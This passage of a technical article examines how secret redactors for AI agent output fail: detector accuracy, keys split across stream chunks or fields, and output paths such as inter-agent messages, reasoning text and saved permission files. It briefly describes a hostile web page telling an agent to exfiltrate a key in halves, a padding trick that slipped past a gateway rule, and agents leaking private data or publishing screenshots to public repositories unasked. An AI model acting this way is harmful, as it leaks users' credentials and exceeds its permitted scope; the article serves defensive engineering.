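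The author compared the two measures on strings from CredData, a public collection of labelled secrets and non-secrets. Recall is the share of real secrets that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real secrets. Entropy, with a threshold of 3.5 bits, reached 70.4% recall and 21.1% precision. The tokenizer measure reached 98.6% recall and 57.3% precision. However, the test only involved classifying strings already picked out in the dataset, which is easier than finding secrets in running text. The author also notes that the tokenizer measure misses passwords like "chibearsfan123" because they are close to ordinary language.

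### Trained detectors

A person can often tell from the surrounding text that a string is a password. Machine-learning detectors are designed to do the same.

Zhou and colleagues built KeySentinel, which starts with 910 regular expressions that deliberately match too many strings. Six filters then discard the harmless ones. One filter splits a string into words and discards it if the words make sense together. This removes strings such as "YourString_is_not_a_TrueSecret", whose entropy of 3.7 bits is high enough to pass an entropy test. Another filter is a small neural network trained to recognise human-chosen passwords. KeySentinel accepts passwords as short as five characters. According to a study that Zhou and colleagues cite, scanners that ignore passwords of ten characters or fewer cover only 37% of passwords.

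On a collection of 11,826 secrets from GitHub, Python packages and programs for the Chinese app WeChat, KeySentinel reached 91.18% precision and 81.71% recall, while Gitleaks reached 26.60% precision and 58.46% recall. Without the word filter, KeySentinel's precision would have been 41.80%, so most of the improvement in precision comes from the filter removing false matches.

Zhou and colleagues also gave 1,000 of the files to two general-purpose language models. GPT-4 Turbo reached 43.76% precision and 38.71% recall, and o1-preview reached 62.80% and 62.50%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would surely do better. o1-preview was also slow, taking almost 20 seconds per file compared with about a third of a second for KeySentinel. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can't wait that long after each one.

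Models trained for the task can score much higher. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.985 for a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1 8B, a fairly small model. F1 combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1. But half of the 3,000 test samples were secrets, and secrets are far rarer in real output.

GitHub learned how much the test material matters when it built a password detector on GPT-3.5-Turbo. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* reports that the detector did reasonably well in internal tests but would "fail spectacularly" in some customers' repositories because it had trouble with unusual file types and structures. After GitHub added customers' reports to its tests, had a larger model check the first one's findings and made other changes, false positives fell by 94% in some cases. GitHub says the new version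 missed very few real passwords but gives no figure for recall. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes its later work with Microsoft on a system that checks possible secrets in context.

A redactor that protects the model request can't ask a language model on somebody else's server whether a string is a secret, because that would send the secret to an outsider. It needs a model that runs locally. In April 2026, OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter, mainly for masking personal data. According to OpenAI's model card, it can run on a laptop or in a browser, and users can choose whether to favour precision or recall. It also detects secrets, but EgoistAI's *OpenAI's Privacy Filter* notes that it struggles with new formats and with harmless strings that look random. A redactor most needs help with these cases, because format rules already handle familiar keys.

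### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose an agent's output contains one million strings, of which 100 are secrets. A detector finds 95% of the secrets and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless strings. It will find 95 secrets, miss 5, and flag about 1,000 harmless strings. Fewer than one in eleven of the roughly 1,095 strings it flags will be secrets.

The same detector looks almost perfect on a test set with equal numbers of secrets and non-secrets:

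| | Agent output | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | 100 | 1,500 |
| Harmless strings | 999,900 | 1,500 |
| Secrets found | 95 | 1,425 |
| Secrets missed | 5 | 75 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 99.9% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Precision depends on how rare secrets are, so precision measured on a balanced test doesn't show what share of alarms will be false in real use. For half the alarms in the agent's output to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless strings.

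Real scans show the same effect. To build their collection, Zhou and colleagues ran existing tools over 1.8 million files and got 709,125 possible secrets. Checking confirmed that 11,826 were real, about one in 60. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials exposed in live web applications, the scanner SecretFinder produced 1,402 false positives, many times the number of credentials in the test set. Another scanner, Titus, reached 78.4% precision but found only 20.6% of the credentials.

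Redactors can reduce false alarms by requiring a second sign, as LangWatch does with its prefixes and context. Suppose only one harmless string in 100 follows a word like "password" or a vendor-style prefix, while 70 of the 100 secrets do. If the detector is equally accurate on these strings, requiring this second sign cuts the false alarms from 1,000 to about 10. But the detector then finds only about 67 secrets instead of 95, because it skips the 30 that have neither.

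A person reviewing a scanner's alerts can ignore false alarms, but a redactor replaces the text immediately, so each false alarm may remove a file name or commit hash that the agent needed.

### What recall on a benchmark measures

Published recall figures are less informative than they look, because a format rule usually finds either all keys of a type or none. Mishra tested three scanners on ten types of key in two test sets, with 40 keys of each type. All 60 results were exactly 0% or 100%. A scanner with 80% recall had therefore recognised eight types and missed two, and testing more keys of the same types would have added no information. A scanner that recognises all ten types may still miss every key of another type.

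The way researchers collect secrets also favours familiar formats. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) compared nine tools on a collection called SecretBench. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, 75%, but found only 6% of the secrets, though the tools have changed a lot since then. *AssetHarvester* (2024) points out that SecretBench's creators used two scanners, TruffleHog and Gitleaks, to find candidates. A secret that both scanners missed never entered the collection, so missing it did not lower any tool's score. Zhou and colleagues used more tools to reduce this bias, but a secret that every tool missed would still be absent.

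A scanner's results also depend on the kind of text. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Gitleaks had a precision of 61.29% on GitHub projects, 16.69% on Python packages and 9.06% on WeChat programs. Mishra found that TruffleHog detected no AWS keys when each was alone in a file, but detected all of them when the file also contained the matching secret key. An agent's tool output mixes fragments of files with error messages, so a score measured on source code may not apply to it.

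A benchmark made up only of vendor keys can overstate how many secrets a redactor catches. Suppose a redactor catches 95% of secrets in known vendor formats and 20% of all others. In the mix GitGuardian found in public code, 55 of every 100 secrets have a known format. The redactor would catch about 52 of those and 9 of the other 45, or 61 in total, but it would score 95% on the benchmark. The 20% is a guess, since few tests measure it. One way to measure it would be to remove a vendor's rule and test the redactor on that vendor's keys, because the redactor will also have no rule for the keys of a company that has just started issuing them.

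## Secrets split across fields, chunks and messages

A redactor can only recognise a key if the whole key is in the text it searches. But software usually splits an agent's output, by sending it in short chunks, storing it in separate fields of a record, or breaking long lines across messages. If a key is split between two pieces, the redactor may find nothing in either, even though anyone who reads both can put the key back together.

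### Holding back the end of a stream

Language models usually send their replies in chunks of a few words, so that users don't have to wait for the whole reply. A redactor that searches each chunk on its own misses any key that spans two of them. TanStack, an open-source toolkit for building chat applications, offers chunk-by-chunk redaction as a faster option, with a warning that it may miss patterns that span chunks.

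To avoid this, the redactor can hold back the end of the text until more arrives. It repeats three steps for every chunk:

1. Add the new chunk to the held text.
2. Search the result and replace every complete secret with a marker.
3. Release everything that cannot belong to an unfinished secret, and hold the rest.

If the longest secret has L characters, holding back the last L − 1 characters received is enough. A partly received secret is missing at least one character, so at most L − 1 of its characters have arrived, and they must be at the end of the text.

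Suppose a 40-character token arrives in chunks of 16 characters, after the words "The deployment token is " (24 characters with the final space). The redactor holds up to 39 characters.

| Chunk | What arrives | Length with held text | Released | Still held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The deployment t" | 16 | Nothing | 16 |
| 2 | "oken is " and 8 characters of the token | 32 | Nothing | 32 |
| 3 | 16 more characters of the token | 48 | "The deplo" | 39 |
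| 4 | The last 16 characters of the token | 55 | "yment token is [REDACTED]" | 0 |

Holding back 38 characters would not always work. If a chunk ended one character before the end of the 40-character token, the redactor would release the token's first character, and the remaining 39 would no longer match.

The redactor now holds each character until 39 more arrive. At 300 characters per second, that is a delay of about an eighth of a second, which few users would notice. The delay matters more when a stream pauses. If a command prints "Continue? (y/n)" and waits for an answer, the redactor holds the whole question and the command seems to have frozen.

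A redactor that knows the exact secrets can avoid most of this delay because it only needs to hold back text that matches the start of one. Aho and Corasick's machine tracks such matches in its state, so the redactor can release the question at once unless the question's last few characters match the start of a secret.

GitLab chose a similar design for its log masker after two earlier versions leaked secrets. According to GitLab's *Continuous masking of masked variables above 4KiB*, the original masker sometimes revealed a whole secret when a program wrote one line in several parts. Its replacement used a library with a small internal buffer and, according to GitLab's *Fix trace short writes when large masks are configured*, could reveal the end of any secret longer than 4,096 bytes. The next version counts how many characters of a secret have matched so far. It writes a marker if the whole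 secret matches and puts the characters back if the match fails.

### Patterns with no maximum length

Many format rules, including the one GitHub now recommends for its installation tokens, set no maximum length L from which to calculate the buffer size. Suppose a redactor that holds 128 characters receives one of the new 520-character tokens. It recognises the first 128 characters and releases a marker in their place. The other 392 characters lack the token's prefix, so the redactor could release them as ordinary text.

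Netresearch's *ADR-088* (2026) describes a way around this in AI software for the web publishing system TYPO3. The redactor keeps the original text and redacts all of it again whenever a chunk arrives, so a match can grow and a single marker still covers it. Searching the already redacted text would fail because the marker `sk-***` contains asterisks, which the rule doesn't allow in a key, so the rule would no longer connect the rest of the key with its prefix. Because the redactor works from the original text, the 128 held characters only have to cover a match up to the point where the rule first recognises it.

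Keeping the original text uses memory, so the first design stopped redacting after 50 KB, and secrets later in a long reply leaked. Netresearch accepted the design on 18 July 2026 and changed it the next day. The new version discards old text only at a point where redacting the two sides separately gives the same result as redacting them together. If a single match runs past 1 MB with no such point, the software drops the middle of the match. A randomised test checks that the released pieces, joined together, equal the redacted full text. Anyone who writes a stream redactor could use the same test.

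This method still needs a rule that matches early. Some rules for private keys require both the opening and the closing line, so they match nothing until the whole key has arrived. A common type of private key is about 1,700 characters long. TanStack holds 50 characters by default and advises developers to hold at least as many as their longest pattern. If a developer added a rule that requires both lines and kept the default, TanStack would release nearly all of the key before the closing line arrived.

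No fixed buffer is safe for these rules, because a secret can always be longer than the buffer. Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* describes a filter that suppresses everything between two markers, and Drupal recommends raising the buffer limit for very long sensitive passages. A safer method is to mask everything from the opening line until the closing line appears. But if an agent mentions the opening line while explaining what a key file looks like, the redactor will hide the rest of the explanation.

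### Checks that come too late

Some guardrails, which are programs that check a model's inputs or outputs against a set of rules, let neighbouring chunks overlap. This helps them detect a split secret but doesn't hold it back. In NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, each chunk has 200 tokens by default (pieces of text, not access tokens). The guardrail checks each chunk together with the last 50 tokens of the previous one, so it can detect a key that crosses the boundary, but the user has already received those 50 tokens. By default, NVIDIA's software also sends the new chunk before checking it. With the safer setting, which checks each chunk first, the guardrail can block only the second part of the key.

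Overlapping pieces work well when no text is released until every piece has been checked. According to LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking*, this gateway for model requests splits any text over 500,000 bytes into overlapping pieces, analyses them and applies all the results to the original text. The overlap must still be at least L − 1 characters.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes in Amazon Bedrock, the company's service for running models. The default mode checks one or more chunks before sending them. The faster mode sends chunks immediately and checks them in the background, but it doesn't support masking. Agents built on Bedrock apply the guardrail every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. If each check covered only those 50 characters, a 40-character token would be split between two checks at 39 of the 50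 positions where it could start.

Much of an agent's work doesn't need streaming. A harness can't run half a tool call, so waiting for the whole call adds little delay. When set to block, Cisco's DefenseClaw, a security gateway for agents, holds streamed tool calls until the stream ends. A harness can also wait for a command's full output before it redacts the text and sends the next model request. The delay is mainly a problem for text that a person reads as it arrives.

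### One secret in several fields

Suppose a team registers the connection string `postgres://deploy:k7Rw2xQ9@db.example.com` with a redactor. When a connection fails, the database software logs the user "deploy", the host "db.example.com" and the password "k7Rw2xQ9" in separate fields. Anyone who reads the record can log in with these values, but the redactor finds no match because the full registered string isn't there. A format rule for connection strings also fails, because it matches on `://` and `@`, which the software removed when it split the string. The password has only eight characters, so it can score at most 3 bits per character in an entropy test.

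For this reason, GitHub advises users not to store structured data as a secret. Microsoft gives the same advice for Azure Pipelines, where registering `{ "foo": "bar" }` as a secret leaves "bar" visible in the logs.

CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool, has a rule for derived secrets that also covers this mistake. In GitHub's example, a team stores its Azure credentials as one JSON secret, and a workflow reads the client ID and client secret from it. The runner masks only the full JSON text, so both values appear in the log. The corrected workflow stores each value as a separate secret. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, has a similar rule. These rules check workflow files written in advance, so they can't detect when an agent opens a JSON file during a task and prints one value from it.

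A redactor could instead parse registered JSON and add only the values of fields with names like "password" or "clientSecret" to its list. Adding every value would work less well, because credential files also contain ordinary values such as a region or an account type, and the redactor would then mask those words everywhere.

Redaction also depends on how the redactor searches the resulting record. Searching each field separately is precise and lets the redactor use the field's name. A rule that masks any field called "password" would solve the problem in the example, but it would leave the password visible if the software had called the field "auth2". Rules based on names also cause false matches. A rule for names containing "token" would hide `max_tokens`, a common setting in agent traces. Some tools skip values that are not text. Honeycomb's *Handle sensitive information* warns that the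 redaction component of the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that gathers and forwards traces, misses card numbers stored as numbers when it searches for forbidden values.

The redactor can also convert the whole record to text and search that. This covers numeric values, and a single rule can match the word "password" followed by a value. However, converting a record to JSON changes some characters. For example, each line break in a private key becomes a backslash and the letter n, so a rule that expects real line breaks will miss the key. A loosely written rule can also run past the end of one field and mask the fields after it, which may leave a record that other software can't read. The parts of a split secret are still separated by field names.

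To find split secrets, the redactor would have to join the fields' values before searching. This works if one field holds the first 20 characters of a token and the next field holds the rest. But in the example, joining the values gives "deploydb.example.comk7Rw2xQ9", which is still not the registered string. The redactor would also have to know the right order and add the missing punctuation. There are 720 ways to pick three fields in order from a record of ten, and each can produce accidental matches. Two harmless numbers, 12 and 34, can match somebody's PIN when joined, and several short identifiers together can look like a long random key. Joining every combination therefore seems worthwhile for raising an alert but not for automatic masking, where searching each field and then the full text would catch most accidental leaks.

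### Line breaks and size limits

Logging software can split a secret that a program printed in one piece. Docker and Kubernetes insert a line break into container logs after 16K bytes of a long line. GitLab's *Secret masking interrupted by newline injected by container logs at 16K offsets* reports that the masker then misses any secret that crosses this point. In a very long line, a randomly placed 40-character token has about a 1 in 420 chance of being split, and a 1,700-character secret has about a 1 in 10 chance.

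The breaks come at a fixed interval, so someone who can propose a code change could make a job print just enough padding to push a secret across one. Agents regularly produce lines long enough to be split, since many harnesses save each message as a single line of JSON, however long the tool result inside it is. GitLab's proposed solution is to remove the extra line breaks before masking.

Line breaks can also interfere when someone registers a secret. Takeyama shows in *Mask multiple lines text in GitHub Actions Workflow* that the `add-mask` command reads only one line. If a job registers the lines "Foo", "Bar" and "Baz" as one value, the runner masks "Foo" and ignores the others, so "Foo Fighters" becomes "*** Fighters". A private key's first line is a standard heading, so the runner would mask the heading and print the key itself into the log. Takeyama replaces each line break with the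 code `%0A` before registering the key.

Safelog, a small log redactor, searches one line at a time, except for private keys, which it follows across lines. It also splits any line longer than a million bytes and misses a secret that spans the split. Its documentation lists both limits.

A size limit is more dangerous when the redactor searches only the first part of a text but the software sends all of it. Agentgateway, an open-source gateway between agents and their tools, had this flaw in its security rules. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, tested a rule that blocked requests containing a certain phrase. The rule worked on small requests, but when Guan put long padding before the phrase, the rule checked only the padding and the gateway forwarded the whole request. A key in the same position would also have passed.

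Since version 1.4.0, a rule can use the request's full text only if all of it fits within the limit. Otherwise the rule fails with an error. A "deny" rule that fails doesn't block the request. Guan notes that the developers therefore recommend "allow" or "require" rules, which block the request when they fail.

### When truncation comes before redaction

Many programs shorten long text before they store it, and the cut may fall inside a secret. *Fix attribute value truncation* (MrAlias, 2024) quotes OpenTelemetry's requirement that the library recording a trace shorten any text value above a configured limit. This happens inside the application, so a redactor that runs later, in the Collector, may receive only part of a key.

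Known-value matching fails on such a fragment because the full value isn't there. A format rule may still work, depending on how many characters it requires. VibeKit's *Built-in Redaction* includes a rule for OpenAI keys that requires 48 characters after `sk-`, so it misses a key that has lost even one. The rule in agent-shield, a code library, accepts 20 characters or more, so it would still catch the same key with 28 characters missing. It misses shorter fragments, but those leave at least 29 characters unknown and are of little use to an attacker. Both rules fail if the program keeps only the end of a long text and cuts off the `sk-`.

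Redacting before truncating avoids the problem. With OpenClaw's *fix(security): OC-07 redact session history credentials and enforce webhook secret*, the software masks the secrets in each piece of text before shortening it to 4,000 characters when an agent looks up an earlier session.

### How much a fragment gives away

A random character from a set of 62 letters and digits carries log₂ 62 ≈ 5.95 bits. A token of 40 such characters therefore holds about 238 bits, and each revealed character removes 5.95. The table shows how long it would take to try every remaining possibility. It assumes 1,000 guesses per second for an attacker who must check each guess with the service, and 10 billion per second for one who can check guesses offline with a powerful graphics card.

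| Characters revealed | Characters unknown | Bits left | Asking the service | Checking offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 119 | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| 30 | 10 | 60 | 27 million years | 2.7 years |
| 34 | 6 | 36 | 1.8 years | 6 seconds |
| 36 | 4 | 24 | 4 hours | Under a second |

A fragment of 30 characters is harmless unless the attacker can check guesses offline, for example against a stolen hash of the token. With 34 characters revealed, the token's safety depends entirely on whether offline checking is possible, since most services would block someone long before 57 billion wrong guesses. The simplest response is to replace any token that has had more than half its characters revealed.

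The calculation assumes that every character is random. If the last six are a checksum, an attacker can compute them from the others. An attacker who has the first 30 characters then has only four left to guess, or 24 bits instead of 60. The calculation doesn't apply to passwords that people choose, because anyone who sees "producti" can guess the rest.

Redactors that deliberately leave part of a secret visible should also account for the secret's length. When OpenClaw leaves ten characters of a random 40-character token visible, the rest still has 179 bits of entropy. A random 18-character value, the shortest that OpenClaw shows in part, has only 48 bits left, which the offline attacker could search in about six hours.

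Someone can also recover a secret by combining fragments from different places. If a log keeps only the first 20 characters of a 40-character token and an error report keeps only the last 20, each fragment is harmless alone, but together they contain the whole token.

### Secrets spread over messages and trace entries

Software that records a stream may store each chunk as a separate entry, which redaction can miss. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41182* (2026), this happened in LangSmith, a service for storing traces of AI applications. Developers could set LangSmith's software to hide a model's output, but the setting only affected the main input and output fields. The software also saved each streamed chunk as an event and left those events unredacted. Anyone with access to the trace could read the events in order and recover the full reply. OSV's *CVE-2026-41182* lists version 0.5.19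 for JavaScript and 0.7.31 for Python as the fixed versions.

Searching each event separately for secrets helps very little, because a model usually produces a key in many small pieces and no single event contains enough of it to match. A redactor must first join the pieces in order. If the agent runs several tools at once, the redactor must also keep their streams separate, or text from one tool may end up in the middle of a key from another.

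Splitting a secret between whole messages is easier still. A hostile web page might instruct an agent to send the first half of a key in one request and the second half in the next. Stream buffers usually don't help. TanStack, for example, releases all held text whenever a new message begins.

A proxy that all of an agent's requests pass through can store values from recent requests, join them and search the result. Like a redactor that joins fields, it has difficulty because the parts may arrive in the wrong order, with other requests in between, or encoded. It also can't detect the key until the last part arrives, when it has already forwarded the others. If it blocks the second half of a random 40-character key, the attacker still has 119 bits to guess. But if the agent has already sent 34 characters, blocking the last six leaves only 36 bits.

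## Output paths that the redactor does not see

A redactor can mask only the text that passes through it. An agent's data leaves by many routes, and most redactors cover only a few of them. A secret on any other route gets out even if it is whole, unaltered and in a well-known format. A redactor also masks only what is written after it starts running, so any secrets the software wrote earlier stay unmasked.

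The table lists the main output paths, the routes by which data leaves the component that holds it. The last column assumes a typical redactor, which the harness applies to tool results and the final reply.

| Output path | Who writes it | When | Does a typical redactor see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reply | The model | At the end of a task | Yes |
| Tool arguments | The model | Before each tool call | Rarely, since the tool needs the real value |
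| Tool results | The tool | After each tool call | Yes |
| Messages between agents | One agent's model | When it hands over work or reports back | Rarely |
| Memory | The model or the harness | During a task, for use in later ones | Rarely |
| Reasoning text | The model | Before a reply or tool call | Rarely, and it may be unable to change it |
| Local transcript | The harness | Throughout the run | Only if the harness writes it from masked text |
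| Trace | The tracing library | After each step | Only if the library has its own redactor |
| Error report | The error-reporting library | When something fails | Rarely |
| Generated file | A tool, on the model's instructions | During a tool call | No |
| Settings file | The harness | When the user approves or changes something | No |
| Network request | A tool or the harness | During a tool call or in the background | No |

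Tool arguments are the values that the model fills in when it requests a tool, such as the text of a command.

### Grafana's two layers

Two redactors in the same system can cover different paths. In Grafana, for example, a sanitizer cleans traces and guards clean model requests. The sanitizer's secret rules come from Gitleaks, but a team has to write the guards' patterns itself. Grafana Labs gives US social security numbers and phone numbers as examples, so a team that copied only those patterns would still send any API keys in its requests to the model.

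| Text | Sanitizer (trace) | Guard (model request) |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Masked | Masked |
| User's message | Left alone by default | Masked |
| Tool arguments and results | Masked, with the widest set of rules | Masked |
| Model's reply | Unclear | Masked only when a later request includes it |
| Model's reasoning | Unclear | Never masked |

"Masked" here means that the layer searches the text, but it can mask a secret only if a rule matches. The sanitizer is off until a developer switches it on. It skips user messages to avoid damaging text that a user pasted in on purpose, such as a database query. If the developer in the deployment example pastes the hosting key into the chat and asks why it fails, the key goes into the trace unmasked.

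Two entries are marked "unclear" because the documentation contradicts itself. According to one passage, the sanitizer applies its most reliable rules to all of the model's text and reasoning, but according to another, neither layer scans generated text. A team that depends on redaction of generated text should test it with a fake key.

The guards skip reasoning text because some model providers attach a signature to it. The signature is a code computed from the exact text, and providers use it to detect changes when the harness sends the reasoning back with the next request. Masking a key would change the text and invalidate the signature. Suppose an agent's login script prints a temporary token, the model mentions the token in its reasoning, and the team's software only then adds it to the guard's patterns. From the next request on, the guard can mask the token in the old tool result but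 not in the reasoning.

### Redacting before sending or on arrival

Grafana's sanitizer runs in the program that sends the trace. The alternative is to redact traces as they arrive at the store.

If the sending program redacts the text before sending it, the secret never leaves the machine. It may also hold the secret, in which case it can use known-value matching. A trace store usually can't, because it has only the text.

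Every program that sends data needs a working redactor. Grafana Labs offers its sanitizer for four programming languages, and each application has to enable it. If a company runs ten agents and each independently has a 95% chance of being set up correctly, the chance that all ten are is about 60%. New rules also have to reach every program. When GitHub changed its installation tokens, a company with ten separate redactors had to fix the rule in each of them.

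Redacting on arrival applies one set of rules to every sender, including agents installed without the team's knowledge. But the secret has already crossed the network by then, and the receiving service may have written it to a request log or a queue before the redactor ran. A team can avoid sending raw secrets to an outside company by running its own collector, such as the OpenTelemetry Collector, and redacting the traces there before forwarding them, although anyone with access to the collector can still read the secrets.

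### Messages between agents

In some systems, a coordinator agent divides a task among worker agents and assembles their answers. The user normally sees only the final reply.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private data travels in the messages between such agents. Its 1,000 scenarios were split evenly among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 private facts, but the task required only three. An agent booking an appointment, for example, needs the patient's name but not the diagnosis. The paper counted a leak whenever a fact the task didn't need appeared on an output path.

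They tried every scenario on five models, both with a single agent and with a coordinator and one worker. After they discarded 21 runs that had timed out or left incomplete records, 4,979 remained. With two agents, the leak rates were:

| Where private data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final reply | 27.2% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these | 68.9% |

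A single agent leaked data in its final reply in 43.2% of runs. Adding a second agent lowered that rate but increased total leakage.

A check on final replies would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked. Of the 4,979 runs, about 3,430 (68.9%) leaked something, but only 27.2% of all runs leaked in the final reply. In 2,076 runs, the reply was clean but a message or the shared memory was not. The paper's headline finding is that checks on final outputs miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the 2,076 runs as a share of all runs, including those that leaked nothing.

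These rates don't carry over directly to passwords and keys. The data was personal information, and 184 of the 226 leaks that the researchers sorted by type were paraphrases, such as "being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnostic code. An API key can't be paraphrased and still work. The models are also old (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among them), and the study counted a message between two agents as a leak even if no outsider read it. Agents' tendency to pass on all the information they have about a task probably does carry over. All five models leaked more in messages between agents than in replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which leaked the least, did so in 3.3% of replies and 28.1% of messages.

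The study also tested a redactor on the final reply, using a smaller set of scenarios without attacks. Leaks in replies fell from 48% to 1%, but leaks on the internal paths stayed at 31%. None of the four agent frameworks the researchers examined had a way to intercept messages between agents or control what went into memory.

El Yagoubi and colleagues checked tool arguments and logs separately, in 100 scenarios per model. Depending on the model, agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. In more than 65%, data leaked through tool arguments or logs while the reply contained none.

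### Reasoning text

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Green and colleagues (2025), as summarised by El Yagoubi and colleagues, found that these models often include private user data in their reasoning even when the answer looks safe. Letting a model reason for longer made this worse.

A model can decide not to send a secret and still leave it in a log. In the AgentLeak sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put private data into tool arguments in 74% of scenarios and into logs in 85%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's reasoning, in which it considered data that it then decided not to send. For example, a model might write in its reasoning, "the config has k7Rw2xQ9 but I shouldn't include that in the summary". The summary would omit the password, but any trace that records the reasoning would contain it.

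### A settings file full of passwords

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. The rule is sometimes a general pattern but often the whole command, including any password in it.

The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for this file in the first three days of November 2026. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, gives the main counts. Apiiro found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (1.1%) contained a total of 1,379 secrets. Adding older versions of the file, the settings files that teams share, and saved agent transcripts brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Saved approvals account for most of that total.

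Apiiro counted a value as a secret only if an AI reviewer accepted it and it either had a known vendor format or was a password next to a public address. Apiiro, which sells security products, didn't test whether any of the secrets worked, although one organisation it notified confirmed that its key was live.

A redactor on tool results can't clean this settings file, because the password is in the command, not its output. It might have prevented some of these leaks by masking the password when the agent first read it from a configuration file. But the model can't write a working login command without the password, and a user may also have typed it into the chat. Many of the values would also have been hard to recognise. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that 743 of the 1,379 secrets were passwords or tokens without a vendor format. Gitleaks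 flagged 564 of the 1,122 files, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Grafana's sanitizer has a rule for assignments such as `PASSWORD=`, which would probably catch many of these passwords in a trace, but it doesn't read the settings file.

Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved the full command to a project file by default. Secrets build up in this file as people use the agent. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) reports that about one in ten files over 8 KB contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes.

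When Claude Code first creates the file in a repository, it tries to keep the file private by configuring Git, the program that tracks the project's versions, to ignore it. But this setting is stored in the user's own Git settings, so it isn't copied to other computers with the project, and it has no effect on a file that Git already tracks. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that people must have created and committed the exposed files by hand. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes this reply but also reports that in 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file, which fits poorly with Cherny's explanation. Some of those developers may have told Claude to commit everything.

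Cherny also wrote that Claude Code "has not done secret scrubbing" and that the team was looking into it. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025, but the reports closed automatically without a fix, according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026).

The file also ends up outside GitHub, in packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026) reports that researchers at Check Point found it there in April 2026. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* counts 428 copies, 33 of them with credentials, in about 46,500 packages.

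Few people thought of this file as an output path, which is part of the problem. The security company UpGuard studied 18,470 public copies to learn what permissions developers give Claude, and remarked in passing that such files "do not contain credentials".

Local files can also leak without anyone publishing them. Reed describes Aoki, malware first seen in October 2026 that copies the local session folders of Claude Code, Codex and other AI tools. Those folders are likely to contain the agent's transcripts.

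### Pictures and background uploads

A text redactor can't read a key in a screenshot. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on GitHub, mostly without knowing it. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains how this happened. Developers had asked their agents to include before-and-after screenshots with proposed code changes. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach pictures, so the agents created public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them.

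The images included customer billing records and an internal payments console. An administrator's page for managing API keys would be just as easy to publish this way. A redactor could run text recognition on every image, but if it misread one character of a secret, known-value matching would miss that secret.

The harness can also send data without a tool call. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* reports that a researcher found Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, uploading developers' entire Git repositories to cloud storage. The researcher had planted a canary, a unique fake secret that reveals where it leaked, in a configuration file. The canary and a database password appeared unmasked in the traffic. Masking tool results would not have protected these secrets, because the upload didn't depend on the agent reading the file.

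### When the raw text is saved first

A redactor can sit on the right path and still run too late. Suppose a harness handles each tool result in this order:

1. Receive the result from the tool.
2. Add it to the local transcript.
3. Mask any secrets.
4. Send the masked text to the model.

The model request is redacted, but the transcript contains the original text. Saving the result immediately lets the run resume after a crash. Swapping steps 2 and 3 fixes the leak and keeps this benefit, but the original text is lost if the redactor masks something by mistake.

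The same problem can arise inside a tracing library. Many libraries collect records and send them in batches, and some save unsent records to disk while the network is down. If the redactor runs only when the library sends records, the records on disk are unmasked.

Some teams clean their stored data afterwards with a scheduled job. If the job runs once an hour, a secret stays readable for half an hour on average, and a backup or search index may copy it in that time. Those copies still contain the secret after the job cleans the original. IT Post reports that Apiiro's count includes 734 secrets that were no longer in the current version of the settings file but that anyone could still read in its Git history. Apiiro also found 211 copies of affected repositories under other accounts, which the original owner can't edit.

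### When something fails

Secrets are most likely to appear in output when a run fails, but developers usually test a redactor on runs that succeed. In the deployment example, the error message contained the hosting key only because the command failed.

A harness may call the redactor only when a tool finishes normally. A command killed for running too long can then return its partial output unmasked. An uncaught error may also crash the harness before it calls the redactor, and the error-reporting library may then collect the values the harness was using, including the raw tool result.

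The redactor can also fail. A program that catches the error will often log the unredacted input that caused it. If the redactor is a separate service, the harness also needs a rule for when it doesn't respond within, say, two seconds. Sending the original text keeps the agent working but leaks any secret in it. Withholding the text is safer, but then every redactor outage stops every agent that depends on it. An attacker can try to cause a timeout with a very long input, so the harness should withhold at least any text that would leave the company.

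There seem to be few measurements of how often this happens. AgentLeak looked for leaks that other tests overlook, but it discarded the 21 runs that timed out or left incomplete records.

### Gateways and what goes around them

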